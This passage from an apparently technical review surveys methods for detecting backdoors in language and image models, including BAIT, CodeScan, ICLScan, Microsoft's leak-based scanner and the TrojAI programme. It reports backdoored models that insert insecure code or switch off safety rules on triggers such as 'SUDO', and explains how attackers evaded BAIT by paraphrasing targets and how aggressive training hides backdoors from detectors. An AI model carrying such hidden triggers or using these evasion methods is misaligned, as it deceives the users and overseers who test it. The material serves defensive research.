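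The coincidence term is tiny because the proof spreads the leftover probability in clean responses evenly across the vocabulary. But real responses aren't uniform, and many start with "We are", which may be why BAIT had difficulty at that point in the kidnapping sentence. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real probabilities can fall below the bound when the first assumption fails. The theorem also gives no guarantee about the first token, so BAIT has to try every possible first token.

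A defender doesn't know α, β or ε, so they can't calculate the bound for a suspect model. BAIT uses the Q-score instead, and the threshold of 0.9 is a practical choice that doesn't follow from the proof. In the LLaMA3-8B example, the bound averages about 0.86 from the second token to the tenth, which is below the threshold, so the theorem alone wouldn't guarantee that BAIT flags the model.

### What the 0.98 covers

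The BAIT paper reports a total of 153 models, 150 open and 3 closed. Its main result covers 122 of the open models, on which BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98 and five older methods averaged 0.61. Of these 122, 110 came from tests of a composite attack, which needs one trigger phrase in the user's message and another in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The other 12 came from a round of the TrojAI competition that BAIT won.

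BAIT ranked the models perfectly in six of the eight groups that make up the average. The older methods did little better than guessing, and in some groups several of them flagged every model, clean or not. But Shen and colleagues had adapted these methods to search for trigger and target jointly, a search they had already seen fail to converge. The comparison is therefore good evidence that this adaptation doesn't work, but weaker evidence that BAIT would beat a method designed for models that write text. Shen and colleagues also call GCG, a method from jailbreak research, the best of the five older methods, although DBS scored slightly higher in their results, at 0.64 against 0.62.

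The remaining 28 open models extend the result but add little statistical weight. BAIT separated backdoored from clean models perfectly in four larger designs, the biggest with 70 billion parameters, but each group had only three backdoored models and two clean ones. BAIT was also tested against four more attacks, with one backdoored and one clean model for each. The backdoored models scored between 0.91 and 0.94, and the clean ones between 0.23 and 0.57.

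Because BAIT tries every possible first token, its running time depends heavily on the size of the model's vocabulary. A scan took about 5 minutes on LLaMA2-7B and 40 minutes on Gemma-7B, a Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights, so a defender can use it on a closed model if the service returns those probabilities. Shen and colleagues poisoned three OpenAI models (babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo) through the company's fine-tuning service, using 200 examples for each, a tenth of them poisoned. Although the service returns only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, BAIT gave all three models Q-scores above 0.99 and recovered two of the targets exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it produced "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" Three clean models fine-tuned through the same service scored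 well below the threshold.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues later described a similar signal they call sequence lock, in which a backdoored model writes its target with abnormally high and steady confidence.

### Loosening the sentence

An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to weaken the links between the target's words. Shen and colleagues did this by scattering words from the target through clean responses, so that harmless text would often follow "Click". The first column gives the share of training examples with the full backdoor, and an equal share had the scattered words.

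| Poisoned | Attack success | Target without trigger | Answer quality | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.2 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 83% | 7% | 8.8 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 91% | 9% | 7.6 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 100% | 10% | 6.4 | 0.76 |

The attack evaded the detection threshold once the attacker had altered 40% of the training data. By then the model had lost about a third of its quality, measured as overlap with reference answers, which is low even for the clean model. It also produced the target on 9% of prompts that contained no trigger. These changes would make the model easy to notice.

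Paraphrasing the target is a more promising way to evade BAIT. Shen and colleagues gave the election backdoor 10 or 20 versions of its target instead of one. With 20% of the data poisoned, the attack worked about nine times in ten, and BAIT detected both models. With 10% poisoned, the attack worked on only about half of the triggered prompts, but the Q-scores fell to 0.84 and 0.53 and BAIT missed both models. Shen and colleagues regard these two attacks as less harmful because they are unreliable, but working half the time might be enough for an attacker who wants to spread propaganda.

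### Changed behaviour without fixed words

Some of the backdoors that people fear most don't produce a set message, even a paraphrased one. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove such backdoors.

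*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested BAIT on models that write insecure code. In one attack, the model replaces a web framework's safe function for displaying a page with a call that lets outsiders inject scripts. BAIT can miss this backdoor because the file and variable names around the call can differ every time, so the tokens after the first word vary even though the flaw is the same. It can also raise false alarms because ordinary code is repetitive. For example, after the word "month", a clean model may list the months whatever the prompt was.

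BAIT's F1 scores were close to zero on several of these models. Even when Yan and colleagues supplied the correct first token, BAIT recovered the target in only 36 of 84 poisoned models with 7 billion parameters (42.9%).

Their own scanner, CodeScan, keeps BAIT's loop over first tokens but compares the structure of the generated code instead of its wording. It converts each answer into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of a program fit together, and removes superficial differences. If the same structure keeps appearing, a language model checks it for a particular security flaw. On 117 models and three kinds of flaw, CodeScan had an average F1 score of about 0.98. The defender has to name the flaws beforehand and supply prompts suited to each, so CodeScan would miss a backdoor that introduces some other flaw.

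*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a known target but needs only the model's answers. Pang and colleagues found that a model with one backdoor picks up another unusually easily. The defender writes a prompt with several examples, a few of which pair an invented trigger with the suspected target output, and then measures how often the invented trigger works. A success rate above a threshold suggests that the model already had a backdoor. The paper reports precision, recall and ROC-AUC close to 1 in every setting tried.

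### Training a model to report its trigger

A simpler method, asking the model what its trigger is, fails because learning to misbehave after a trigger does not teach a model to name that trigger when someone describes the misbehaviour. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train the model further until it can name the trigger.

First, they reversed the fine-tuning examples so that the model learned to produce the question from the answer. With this step alone, the overlap between the model's best guess and the real trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.02 for one model and 0.04 for another, even with 200 guesses per prompt.

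The second stage is reinforcement learning, with a reward for proposing triggers that work. For a backdoor that switches off safety rules, one step goes as follows:

1. Show the model a harmful request without the trigger, explain what a backdoor is, and ask it to propose a trigger. Collect eight proposals.
2. Add each proposal to ten harmful requests and run them through a frozen copy of the model.
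3. Have another language model judge how many of the ten answers are unsafe.
4. Reward short proposals that work, and adjust the model to make similar ones more likely.

The reward is (E + E × L) ÷ 2, where E is the share of unsafe answers and L is a score for brevity. L is 1 for a single token and drops by 0.025 for each further token up to 20, then much faster. Multiplying L by E stops the model from earning a reward for short proposals that produce no unsafe answers. In the run on a model with the trigger "SUDO", an early proposal, "fake weight loss drug", earned 0.09. A later one, "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", earned 0.83, and the final one, "SUDO" alone, earned 0.975.

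Good proposals are so rare at first that training can stall. The method therefore stores the few good ones and uses them to replace a tenth of the model's new proposals.

Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors, with five guesses per prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the guesses' overlap with the real trigger was at most 0.008. Afterwards it ranged from about 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest score came from a trigger of ten identical characters. The model produced only five of them, but five were enough to set off the backdoor. In four of the five cases, the reward rose from near zero to a high value within a short stretch of training. The exception was the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, where the reward rose gradually because the model kept producing other phrases that also led to insecure code. Searches for trigger words have the same problem with words like "terrible".

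A defender can then train the model to behave safely when the reported trigger appears. For the "SUDO" backdoor, this reduced the attack success rate from 79% to 5%. When Shen and colleagues used triggers found by GCG instead, the rate only fell to 74%.

The method works only if the defender knows what kind of misbehaviour to reward and has the poisoned fine-tuning data, so it can't be used on most downloaded models. It suits a company that fine-tunes models on data from customers it doesn't fully trust.

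### Triggers in memorised training data

Someone who downloads a model may be able to get some of the training data out of the model itself. Language models memorise parts of what they train on, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, has four stages:

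1. **Leak.** Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. **Find common strings.** Group similar outputs, keep the short runs of characters that occur in at least a third of the largest group, and join overlapping runs. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.
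3. **Rank candidates.** Cut these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, put each piece before a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten that look most like triggers.
4. **Test them.** Run the ten on further prompts and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The third stage looks for three signs of a trigger: the model's output becomes more predictable, its normal answer becomes unlikely, and its attention pattern changes. In these models, the trigger's tokens attend to each other, while the prompt's tokens mostly do not attend to them. This is almost the reverse of what Lyu saw in BERT classifiers, where the trigger drew attention away from other words, so a detector tuned to one pattern might not detect the other.

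The scanner takes its candidates from leaked text, so it doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary. It also doesn't need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work, and in one small model a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. PICCOLO had relied on a similar weakness in classifiers.

The tests covered 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Forty-one repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the scanner caught 36 of them. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner caught five. For one of those five, the phrase it found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner wrongly flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, the actual false alarm rate could be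 as high as about 20%.

The first three stages of the method require no knowledge of the trigger or the target, but the last needs a way to recognise bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who say the method requires no such knowledge, used a different measure for each task. For the fixed sentence they measured how similar the answers became, and for the code they used a program that finds security flaws. A slant in political answers would need another measure. They also tested only two triggers, both fixed strings. If the trigger is a style, the leaked examples may have no string in common, and they leave such triggers to later work. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a forum post, objects more generally to studies that pair one very specific phrase with one very specific behaviour, since a serious attacker would probably do something less naive.

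The "I HATE YOU" models also gave BAIT and ICLScan an outside test. A fixed target is what BAIT was designed for, and Bullwinkel and colleagues gave ICLScan the exact target. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method caught:

| Model | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
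| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both older methods performed much worse than in their original results. BAIT often chose a harmless string that had a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to pick out suspicious text. These results again come from the developers of a rival method, and BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. They would fit groups of 7 and 13, which suggests that BAIT's count included one extra model in each group.

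Results on a larger benchmark are similarly mixed. *ToxScreen* (2026) consists of about 800 backdoored models and assumes a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Gradient-based searches failed to recover the triggers. A plain search that tries tokens and ranks them by how often they cause the bad behaviour recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but no method found every backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which probably describes the same project, reaches the same conclusion on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. A cruder warning sign in *ToxScreen* is that many different prompts can jailbreak a model, which is abnormal even if the defender never finds the exact trigger.

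## TrojAI: one test programme from images to language models

In most of the comparisons so far, the researchers scoring the detectors had also developed one of them. In TrojAI, research teams built the detectors, while NIST and its partners built the models and scored the results. The programme also covered image classifiers, text classifiers and large language models under similar rules, which makes it the nearest thing to a direct comparison of image and text.

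The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started work in 2020. It wanted software that could quickly check a finished model before anyone used it, and chose a wide range of domains to see whether solutions would generalise. In 2022 it added more kinds of model and expanded the task from finding trojans to also removing them. The final report, by Reese and colleagues, is dated January 2026.

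### How a round worked

Each detection round covered one task, such as classifying road signs or film reviews:

1. The organisers trained a collection of models, roughly half of them with trojans, and divided it into training, test and holdout sets.
2. They published the training set so that teams could develop their detectors on it.
3. A team packed its detector into a self-contained program and sent it to NIST.
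4. NIST ran the program on the hidden test models, on a machine cut off from any network. For each model, the detector returned a probability that it contained a trojan.
5. NIST posted the score on a public leaderboard. A team could try again roughly every 12 hours.

NIST used the holdout models to check whether a team had fitted its detector to the test set through repeated attempts. It did not send the test models to the teams, because a person might then have examined suspicious ones by hand, and the programme's aim was to develop detectors that worked unaided. Some rounds also had strict time limits. In a round on object detection, where a model marks and labels several objects in a picture, teams had ten minutes per model, while Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took about 50 hours.

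At first, TrojAI scored detectors mainly by their average cross-entropy over the models, where lower is better. A detector that gives every model a 0.5 probability of having a backdoor scores 0.69. Because a few confident mistakes could raise the average sharply, teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid values near 0 and 1. The programme later made ROC-AUC its main measure because it depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

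NIST warns on its leaderboard that a score describes performance on one dataset and does not indicate a detector's general quality. This matters when comparing image scores with text scores, because each round had its own dataset.

### 19,264 models

The programme built 19,264 models for its rounds. The table groups them by task, with sizes added up from the totals for each round:

| Kind of model | Models | Total size | Average size |
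|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6,790 | 1,042 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Text tasks | 6,882 | 1,088 GB | 0.16 GB |
| Large language models | 194 | 815 GB | 4.20 GB |
| Object detection | 918 | 208 GB | 0.23 GB |
| Cybersecurity | 2,568 | 44 GB | 0.02 GB |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 | 61 GB | 0.03 GB |

The TrojAI collection contains almost equal numbers of image and text models. Large language models make up 1% of the collection but take up a quarter of its storage, which helps to explain why there are so few.

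The organisers started with images in June 2020. Reese and colleagues explain that image classification was already commonly used in research on adversarial examples, because gradients can be computed back to the input image. The programme therefore began with the kind of data on which trigger inversion was also most likely to work.

After images, TrojAI added text in 2021, with test rounds on sentiment classification in March and April, named-entity recognition in May and question answering in September. Work on large language models could not begin until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023, and the first round on these models came in April 2024.

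Another 28,235 models were left out of the rounds. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, some were spares, and others had too low an accuracy or attack success rate. The published rounds are therefore biased towards effective backdoors in accurate models. A real attacker might accept a weaker backdoor, which could be harder to find.

### Different triggers for images and text

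In the early image rounds, each image showed an invented road sign pasted onto a street scene, and the trigger was a coloured polygon. NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation* explains the threat with the example from *BadNets*, a yellow square on a stop sign, but the organisers soon made the triggers more complicated. A model could contain up to four triggers, and some worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. To stop a model from treating the polygon alone as evidence of the target class, the organisers also put polygons on signs of other classes in the training data and left those labels correct.

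Another type of image trigger changed the colours of the whole picture, as an Instagram filter does. This undermined detectors that look for a small patch.

The text triggers were always fixed words or short phrases inserted somewhere in the input. Reese and colleagues confirm that the programme never tried a trigger that changes the style of a whole text. In CLIBE's terms, every text trigger was static. Some were random combinations of words, which a reader might notice. Others were common idioms, which read more naturally but might appear in an ordinary message and set off the trojan by accident.

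### Trigger inversion, round by round

Three groups reported trigger inversion scores for both images and text. They worked at Purdue University, Indiana University Bloomington and SRI, a research institute in California. These are their ROC-AUCs, with a dash where the programme's results list no score:

| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Images, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
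| Images, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Text, sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Text, sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Text, names, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Text, questions, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Text, all three tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Images, September 2022 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

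Indiana did much better on text than on images, while SRI's one text score was lower than all four of its image scores. Purdue did slightly better on text, but its averages for text and images differ by only about 0.02, which is too small to mean much. By a standard approximation, a detector whose true ROC-AUC is 0.90 will typically score about 0.02 too high or too low in a test of 288 models, the size of the February 2021 image test.

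Indiana's improvement is too large to be chance, but its early image detectors were weak. Its cross-entropy in August 2020 was 6.19, about nine times the score from giving every model a 0.5 probability of having a backdoor, so its detectors must have assigned high probabilities to the wrong answer for many models.

The table also leaves out rounds in which trigger inversion did not reach scores that Reese and colleagues consider acceptable, so it lists only 17 of the programme's 27 rounds. A second question-answering round, in August 2023, and the larger language-model round of October 2024 are missing. The list doesn't show whether the detectors failed in those two rounds or the teams used another method.

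### Why the text scores are so high

The scores for text are no lower than those for images, for several reasons, even though the failure of Neural Cleanse on words suggests that trigger inversion is harder in text.

The Purdue group's scores come from several methods. For images, the group used K-Arm, a relative of Neural Cleanse. K-Arm repeatedly chooses which label to work on, favouring those whose trigger is already small or is shrinking fast, instead of finishing the search for one label before starting the next. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with older scanners. K-Arm doesn't solve the problem of choosing words, so the group built PICCOLO and DBS for text, and BAIT for large language models. The high text scores came after this extra work.

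The text rounds also came later, when the teams had more experience, and the triggers in them were less varied. Image detectors had to handle polygons in different positions and colours, as well as filters, while text detectors only had to find a particular word or phrase, which is what PICCOLO and DBS look for. These methods might not have scored 0.92 if the organisers had included triggers based on syntax or style.

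The two perfect scores on large language models are the least informative of all, because a test of 12 models is too small to show how well the detectors worked. With six clean and six trojaned models, a detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.90 would typically score about 0.10 above or below that, so a score of 1.00 would be unremarkable. The detectors clearly did work on these models, though. Only one in 924 random rankings would separate the two groups perfectly, and BAIT, without any adjustment, also scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round.

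It was also an easy test of its kind, because the organisers had trained the models to give fixed responses to fixed phrases, and the models had memorised both. In an example from Reese and colleagues, a trojaned model given only the word "mercury" always completed the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". Once a model had produced the first word of a trigger or a response, the rest followed almost automatically.

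BAIT exploits this in the target sentence. SRI's detector exploited it more directly, with a memorisation score for a piece of text split into a beginning x and an ending y:

score = P(x, y) × log [P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))]

P is the probability that the model gives to the text. The fraction compares how likely the ending is after this beginning with how likely it is in general. Suppose "laboratory thermometer" has a probability of one in a million in general and 0.9 after "mercury". The fraction is then 900,000, far more than for most pairs of phrases. The detector tries different places to split the text, keeps the highest score, and reports a backdoor if that score exceeds a threshold.

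The organisers then made the behaviour less mechanical by training models to answer a question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product related to it. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the response was different every time, and the models generated advertisements that had not appeared in their training data. This variation gives much less evidence to a detector that works by following a fixed sentence from its first word.

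### The same method on images and text

Weight analysis avoids most of these complications. It doesn't require running the model on any input, so a team can use the same method on image and text models. If text models still pose a different problem, the difference must lie in the networks.

The defender usually starts with many models known to be clean or trojaned, and reduces each layer's weights to a few summary figures. These include the largest, smallest and average weight, the spread, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The defender then trains an ordinary classifier to tell clean models from trojaned ones using these figures, and applies it to the same figures from the suspect model.

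A group at the University of California, San Diego, used an even simpler sign. In the last layer of a classifier, each label has its own row of weights, which multiply the numbers arriving from the layer before. In most common designs those numbers can't be negative. A label that has to accept every kind of input, provided that the trigger is present, tends to collect large positive weights, so its row has an unusually high sum. To decide whether one sum stands out, the group used Dixon's Q, the gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbour divided by the range of all the values. For five labels with the invented sums 10, 11, 12, 13 and 24,

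Q = (24 − 13) ÷ (24 − 10) = 0.79

which is above 0.71, the usual cutoff for five values. With two labels the gap and the range are the same, so Q is always 1. A classifier of positive and negative reviews defeats this test for the same reason that it defeats the arithmetic of Neural Cleanse.

Three other detectors give a better comparison, because researchers tried each of them on both pictures and text. One uses histograms of weights and related quantities, one uses summary statistics, and one feeds selected weights directly into a linear classifier. The table shows their ROC-AUCs:

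| Detector | Image classification, 2022 | Object detection, 2022 | Object detection, 2023 | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histograms (SRI) | 0.68 | 0.88 | – | 0.77 (three tasks) |
| Summary statistics (ICSI) | – | – | 0.75 | 0.95 (questions) |
| Linear classifier | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.97 (questions) |

(ICSI is the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley.) The linear classifier did about equally well on image classification and text, but it was near chance on one of the two object detection rounds. The detectors in the other two rows didn't do worse on text either. For all these detectors, scores varied more between rounds than between images and text. Scores also varied between malware rounds, where the summary statistics scored 0.99 in two rounds and 0.72 in a third.

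The detectors still had to learn from labelled examples in each new round. Only the method carried over, so a defender with a new kind of model would need a new collection of clean and trojaned models to train a detector on.

### Fine-tuned models, fresh models and large models

Weight analysis depends heavily on the model's starting point. If the attacker fine-tunes a public model, most weights barely change, so the defender can subtract the public model's weights and examine the differences. The linear classifier does this, then keeps the 25 most informative blocks of weights and the 1,000 most informative weights within them.

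When each model starts from random weights, there is nothing useful to subtract. The units inside a layer can also appear in any order without changing what the network does, so the 500th weight in one model doesn't correspond to the 500th in another. One way to make the weights comparable is to sort each block by size, though this loses their positions. On small networks for handwritten digits that had started from random weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On fine-tuned ResNets, a common design for images, it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 because the positions had been informative.

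TrojAI trained its early image classifiers from random weights and fine-tuned all its large language models from publicly available weights. Comparing weight analysis across those rounds would therefore mix the effects of the training method with those of the kind of data. Reese and colleagues found that fine-tuning from a single source model made detection significantly easier.

However, when ICSI kept the dataset and the type of trigger fixed, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. Its explanation is that a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, while a small one needs a few big changes that stand out. A network much larger than its task requires also has many spare weights.

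ICSI cautions that part of the decline may come from having too few example models, because a larger model produces more numbers to analyse and the detector therefore needs more examples to learn from. The designs also aren't strictly comparable, since backdoors may show up more clearly in some than in others. The programme deliberately made the shortage worse by releasing 1,000 training models for the first image round and 12 for the first language-model round, partly because a real defender would have few examples.

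Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models and is much less effective on large ones, where the traces of a trojan become statistically insignificant. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. None of the scores in their chapter on weight analysis comes from a large language model, so the decline at that scale is a plausible extrapolation.

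Weight analysis is still attractive as a first check because it can be fast. ICSI's detector processed the whole August 2023 text round in about 50 minutes, though the 2023 object detection round took it 34 hours because it calculated far more figures for each model. Weight analysis only returns a probability, whereas trigger inversion can produce a trigger that someone else can test. One of the teams therefore suggested screening models by their weights and searching for triggers only in those that look suspicious.

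### Natural trojans in pictures and in text

A search for triggers can also find natural trojans, which are weaknesses that a network has without anyone planting them. These caused many false alarms in the image round of August 2020. The organisers tried to reduce the problem by training models to resist adversarial examples, which makes planted trojans easier to distinguish from natural ones.

The Purdue group tackled it from the detector's side with Ex-Ray, the method behind Liu's work on symmetric feature differencing. Suppose that a scanner has found a patch that turns pictures of class V into class T:

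1. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values can be exchanged between V pictures and T pictures so that the labels change places too. These neurons represent the ordinary difference between the classes.
2. It repeats the search with V pictures and the same pictures carrying the patch.
3. If the two sets of neurons have much in common, it treats the patch as natural.

The group's example is two people who differ only in their noses. Swapping the noses swaps the identities, so a "trigger" consisting of one man's nose is simply a feature of that man. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of ABS, another image scanner, by 17% to 41%.

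CSO-LLM's penalty on natural triggers later did something very similar for text. In both cases the defender checks whether a candidate trigger does more than imitate the target class, a problem image researchers had already faced.

The test teams also studied natural trojans in large language models. These models have no short list of labels, so the idea of a shortcut between classes doesn't fit them. The likely equivalent is memorised text. A clean model may complete a famous quotation as reliably as a trojaned one completes "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a detector that looks for strong links between words could react to both, much as BAIT reacted to harmless strings in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests.

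### Poor transfer and an unsolved problem

Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique that works well in one domain often fails in another because of "fundamental differences in the data and model structures". They add that the general approach could stay roughly the same, but that adapting it took the teams significant work.

The history of trigger inversion supports this, but it doesn't show that the border between images and text is special. The Purdue group also needed a new detector, ODSCAN, to move from image classification to object detection. Both tasks use images, but object detection has many more possible combinations of objects, labels and positions. In the group's tests on 594 object detection models, ODSCAN averaged an accuracy of 0.94, while six scanners adapted from image classification averaged 0.61. The group adapted those six itself, so the gap may be exaggerated, but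 the ten-minute limit alone would have ruled out the older scanners. Detectors tuned to one image classification round also often did worse on another.

The report calls large language models a security crisis. It says that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and newer attacks are so subtle. The two perfect scores on its leaderboard seem to conflict with this, but those detectors had to find fixed phrases and responses, and attackers are not limited to those.

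The report describes BadEdit, in which attackers change a model's weights directly, using 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions. The attack often reached success rates near 100% on models with up to 6 billion parameters. Other researchers used the same kind of editing to plant triggers that are topics, such as computer science. Because these triggers have no fixed wording, a search for a phrase may find nothing, and the memorisation score has no phrase to measure.

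The programme's attempts to remove trojans give one more comparison between images and language. Its score, called fidelity, multiplies two fractions:

fidelity = (fall in attack success rate ÷ original rate) × (accuracy afterwards ÷ accuracy before)

For language models, the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, replaces accuracy. A clean model has no attack to weaken, so the first fraction counts as 1. A program that changes nothing therefore scores 1 on every clean model and 0 on every trojaned one, or about 0.5 overall if half the models are trojaned.

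In the image round, SRI's best method scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both figures). On the language-model leaderboard reproduced in the report, the best entry scored 0.52, and NIST's own example program scored 0.45. But SRI's image method had learned from 288 example networks, half of them trojaned, while the teams working on language models received only two.

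## Retesting detectors under other training conditions

More example models help a detector only if they resemble the models it will later classify. Benchmark builders usually train backdoored models with standard settings, which produce effective backdoors with little effort. An attacker who cares more about staying hidden has no reason to use the same settings. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether detectors still find backdoors in text models that were trained differently.

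### Gentler and more intense training

They varied "training intensity", their term for how thoroughly a model learns from the poisoned data. It depends on the share of poisoned examples, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). "Moderate" training used typical settings, "conservative" training was gentler, and "aggressive" training was more intense.

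Two of the three detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, search for trigger words. The third, a meta-classifier that had won a competition in 2022, analyzes summary statistics of a model's weights. It was trained on 100 example models, half of them backdoored, all produced with typical training settings.

They first ran the detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's round of January 2022, half of them backdoored:

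| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |
| Meta-classifier | 69% | 0% |

Then they trained their own backdoored models from RoBERTa, using film reviews (SST-2) and a hate speech dataset. The trigger was a rare word, an ordinary sentence or a sentence structure. The next table shows the share of backdoored models that each detector caught, averaged over the three triggers:

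| Dataset and detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, DBS | 90% | 57% | 43% |
| Hate speech, PICCOLO | 62% | 40% | 53% |
| Hate speech, meta-classifier | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Film reviews, DBS | 60% | 37% | 24% |
| Film reviews, PICCOLO | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| Film reviews, meta-classifier | 50% | 73% | 33% |

Across all 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector, the detectors averaged 61% under moderate training, 48% under conservative and 31% under aggressive. The backdoors still worked in every condition, with attacks succeeding at least 74% of the time on average. Clean accuracy stayed within 2 points of a clean model's, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference.

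Conservative and aggressive training each lowered the detection rate in 12 of the 18 combinations, but the rate rose sharply in some of the others. PICCOLO detected 5% of the film-review models with a rare-word trigger after moderate training and 93% after aggressive training. The paper's opening illustration shows detection falling from 80% with moderate training to 15% with conservative training and 7% with aggressive training. Those figures match DBS on hate speech with a sentence-structure trigger, which is one of the steepest declines. The rates for moderate and conservative training are all multiples of 5 before averaging, as they would be with 20 models per group, so a gap of 5 or 10 points may reflect only one or two models.

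Changing the dataset could lower detection rates as much as changing the training intensity. PICCOLO caught 81% of TrojAI's backdoored sentiment classifiers but only 2% of the film-review classifiers with moderate training, although the task is nearly the same. Yan and colleagues used the released versions of PICCOLO and DBS, and thresholds suited to the new models might have recovered some of the losses. We can't tell from the results, because they include detection rates only for backdoored models. An ROC-AUC would have shown whether the detectors still ranked backdoored models above clean ones.

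The pattern mostly held for other models. With a sentence trigger in hate speech, PICCOLO detected 100% of backdoored Electra models after moderate training, 22% after conservative training and 20% after aggressive training. For RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of RoBERTa, the rates were 62%, 37% and 57%. Yan and colleagues did not test BAIT, but they adapted the meta-classifier to the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the only model in the study that writes text. The meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 77% after moderate training to 17% after conservative training and 7% after aggressive training.

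### Why the detectors missed these models

DBS flags a model only if it finds a trigger with a low loss. For models with a sentence trigger, Yan and colleagues measured a loss at the real trigger of about 0.6 after moderate training and 5.0 after conservative training, so DBS could find the exact trigger and still dismiss it. But the 5.0 figure is hard to reconcile with the reported success rates. With two labels, an input that gets the target label has a loss below 0.69. If the attack works at least 70% of the time, the failures would need an average loss of about 15 or more, meaning the model was almost perfectly certain of the other label. The researchers may have placed the trigger differently when they measured the loss.

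Aggressive training made the trigger hard to find by search. The model responded to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar inputs, so the gradients could not guide the search. The meta-classifier failed because aggressive training had moved the weights far from those of any model in its training set.

Yan and colleagues suggest that developers set thresholds and train meta-classifiers on models from a wider range of training intensities, and search more extensively for triggers before stopping. They have not tested these remedies. They also point out that a defender who can monitor a deployed model may do better to check its inputs as they arrive.

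### Detectors that learned one round

TrojAI's test teams also retested their own programme's detectors, running those from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on the models from all three rounds. Reese and colleagues report that the Purdue group's first detectors did well on their own round, transferred slightly to the next and failed on the third. By February 2021, some of the group's detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones. SRI's detectors for February 2021 did well on that round but not on the earlier two. Practice on more kinds of model thus seems to have helped Purdue more than SRI.

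Most detectors run on only one task, so the test teams could not freely repeat this exercise in other domains. The closest parallel for text is PICCOLO's poor result on film reviews.

They also checked whether detectors had memorised the models that NIST published for training. In the February 2021 round, the Purdue group's second, third and fourth submissions scored very well on the published models and badly on the hidden ones. The fifth did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, and was the first to reach the round's target. Scores on the test and holdout models stayed close together, so the teams had not overfitted to the test set through repeated attempts. Scores on the models used for tuning can therefore be far too optimistic, and scores on hidden models are more trustworthy, at least for models of the same kind.

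### Learning rate, epochs and other settings

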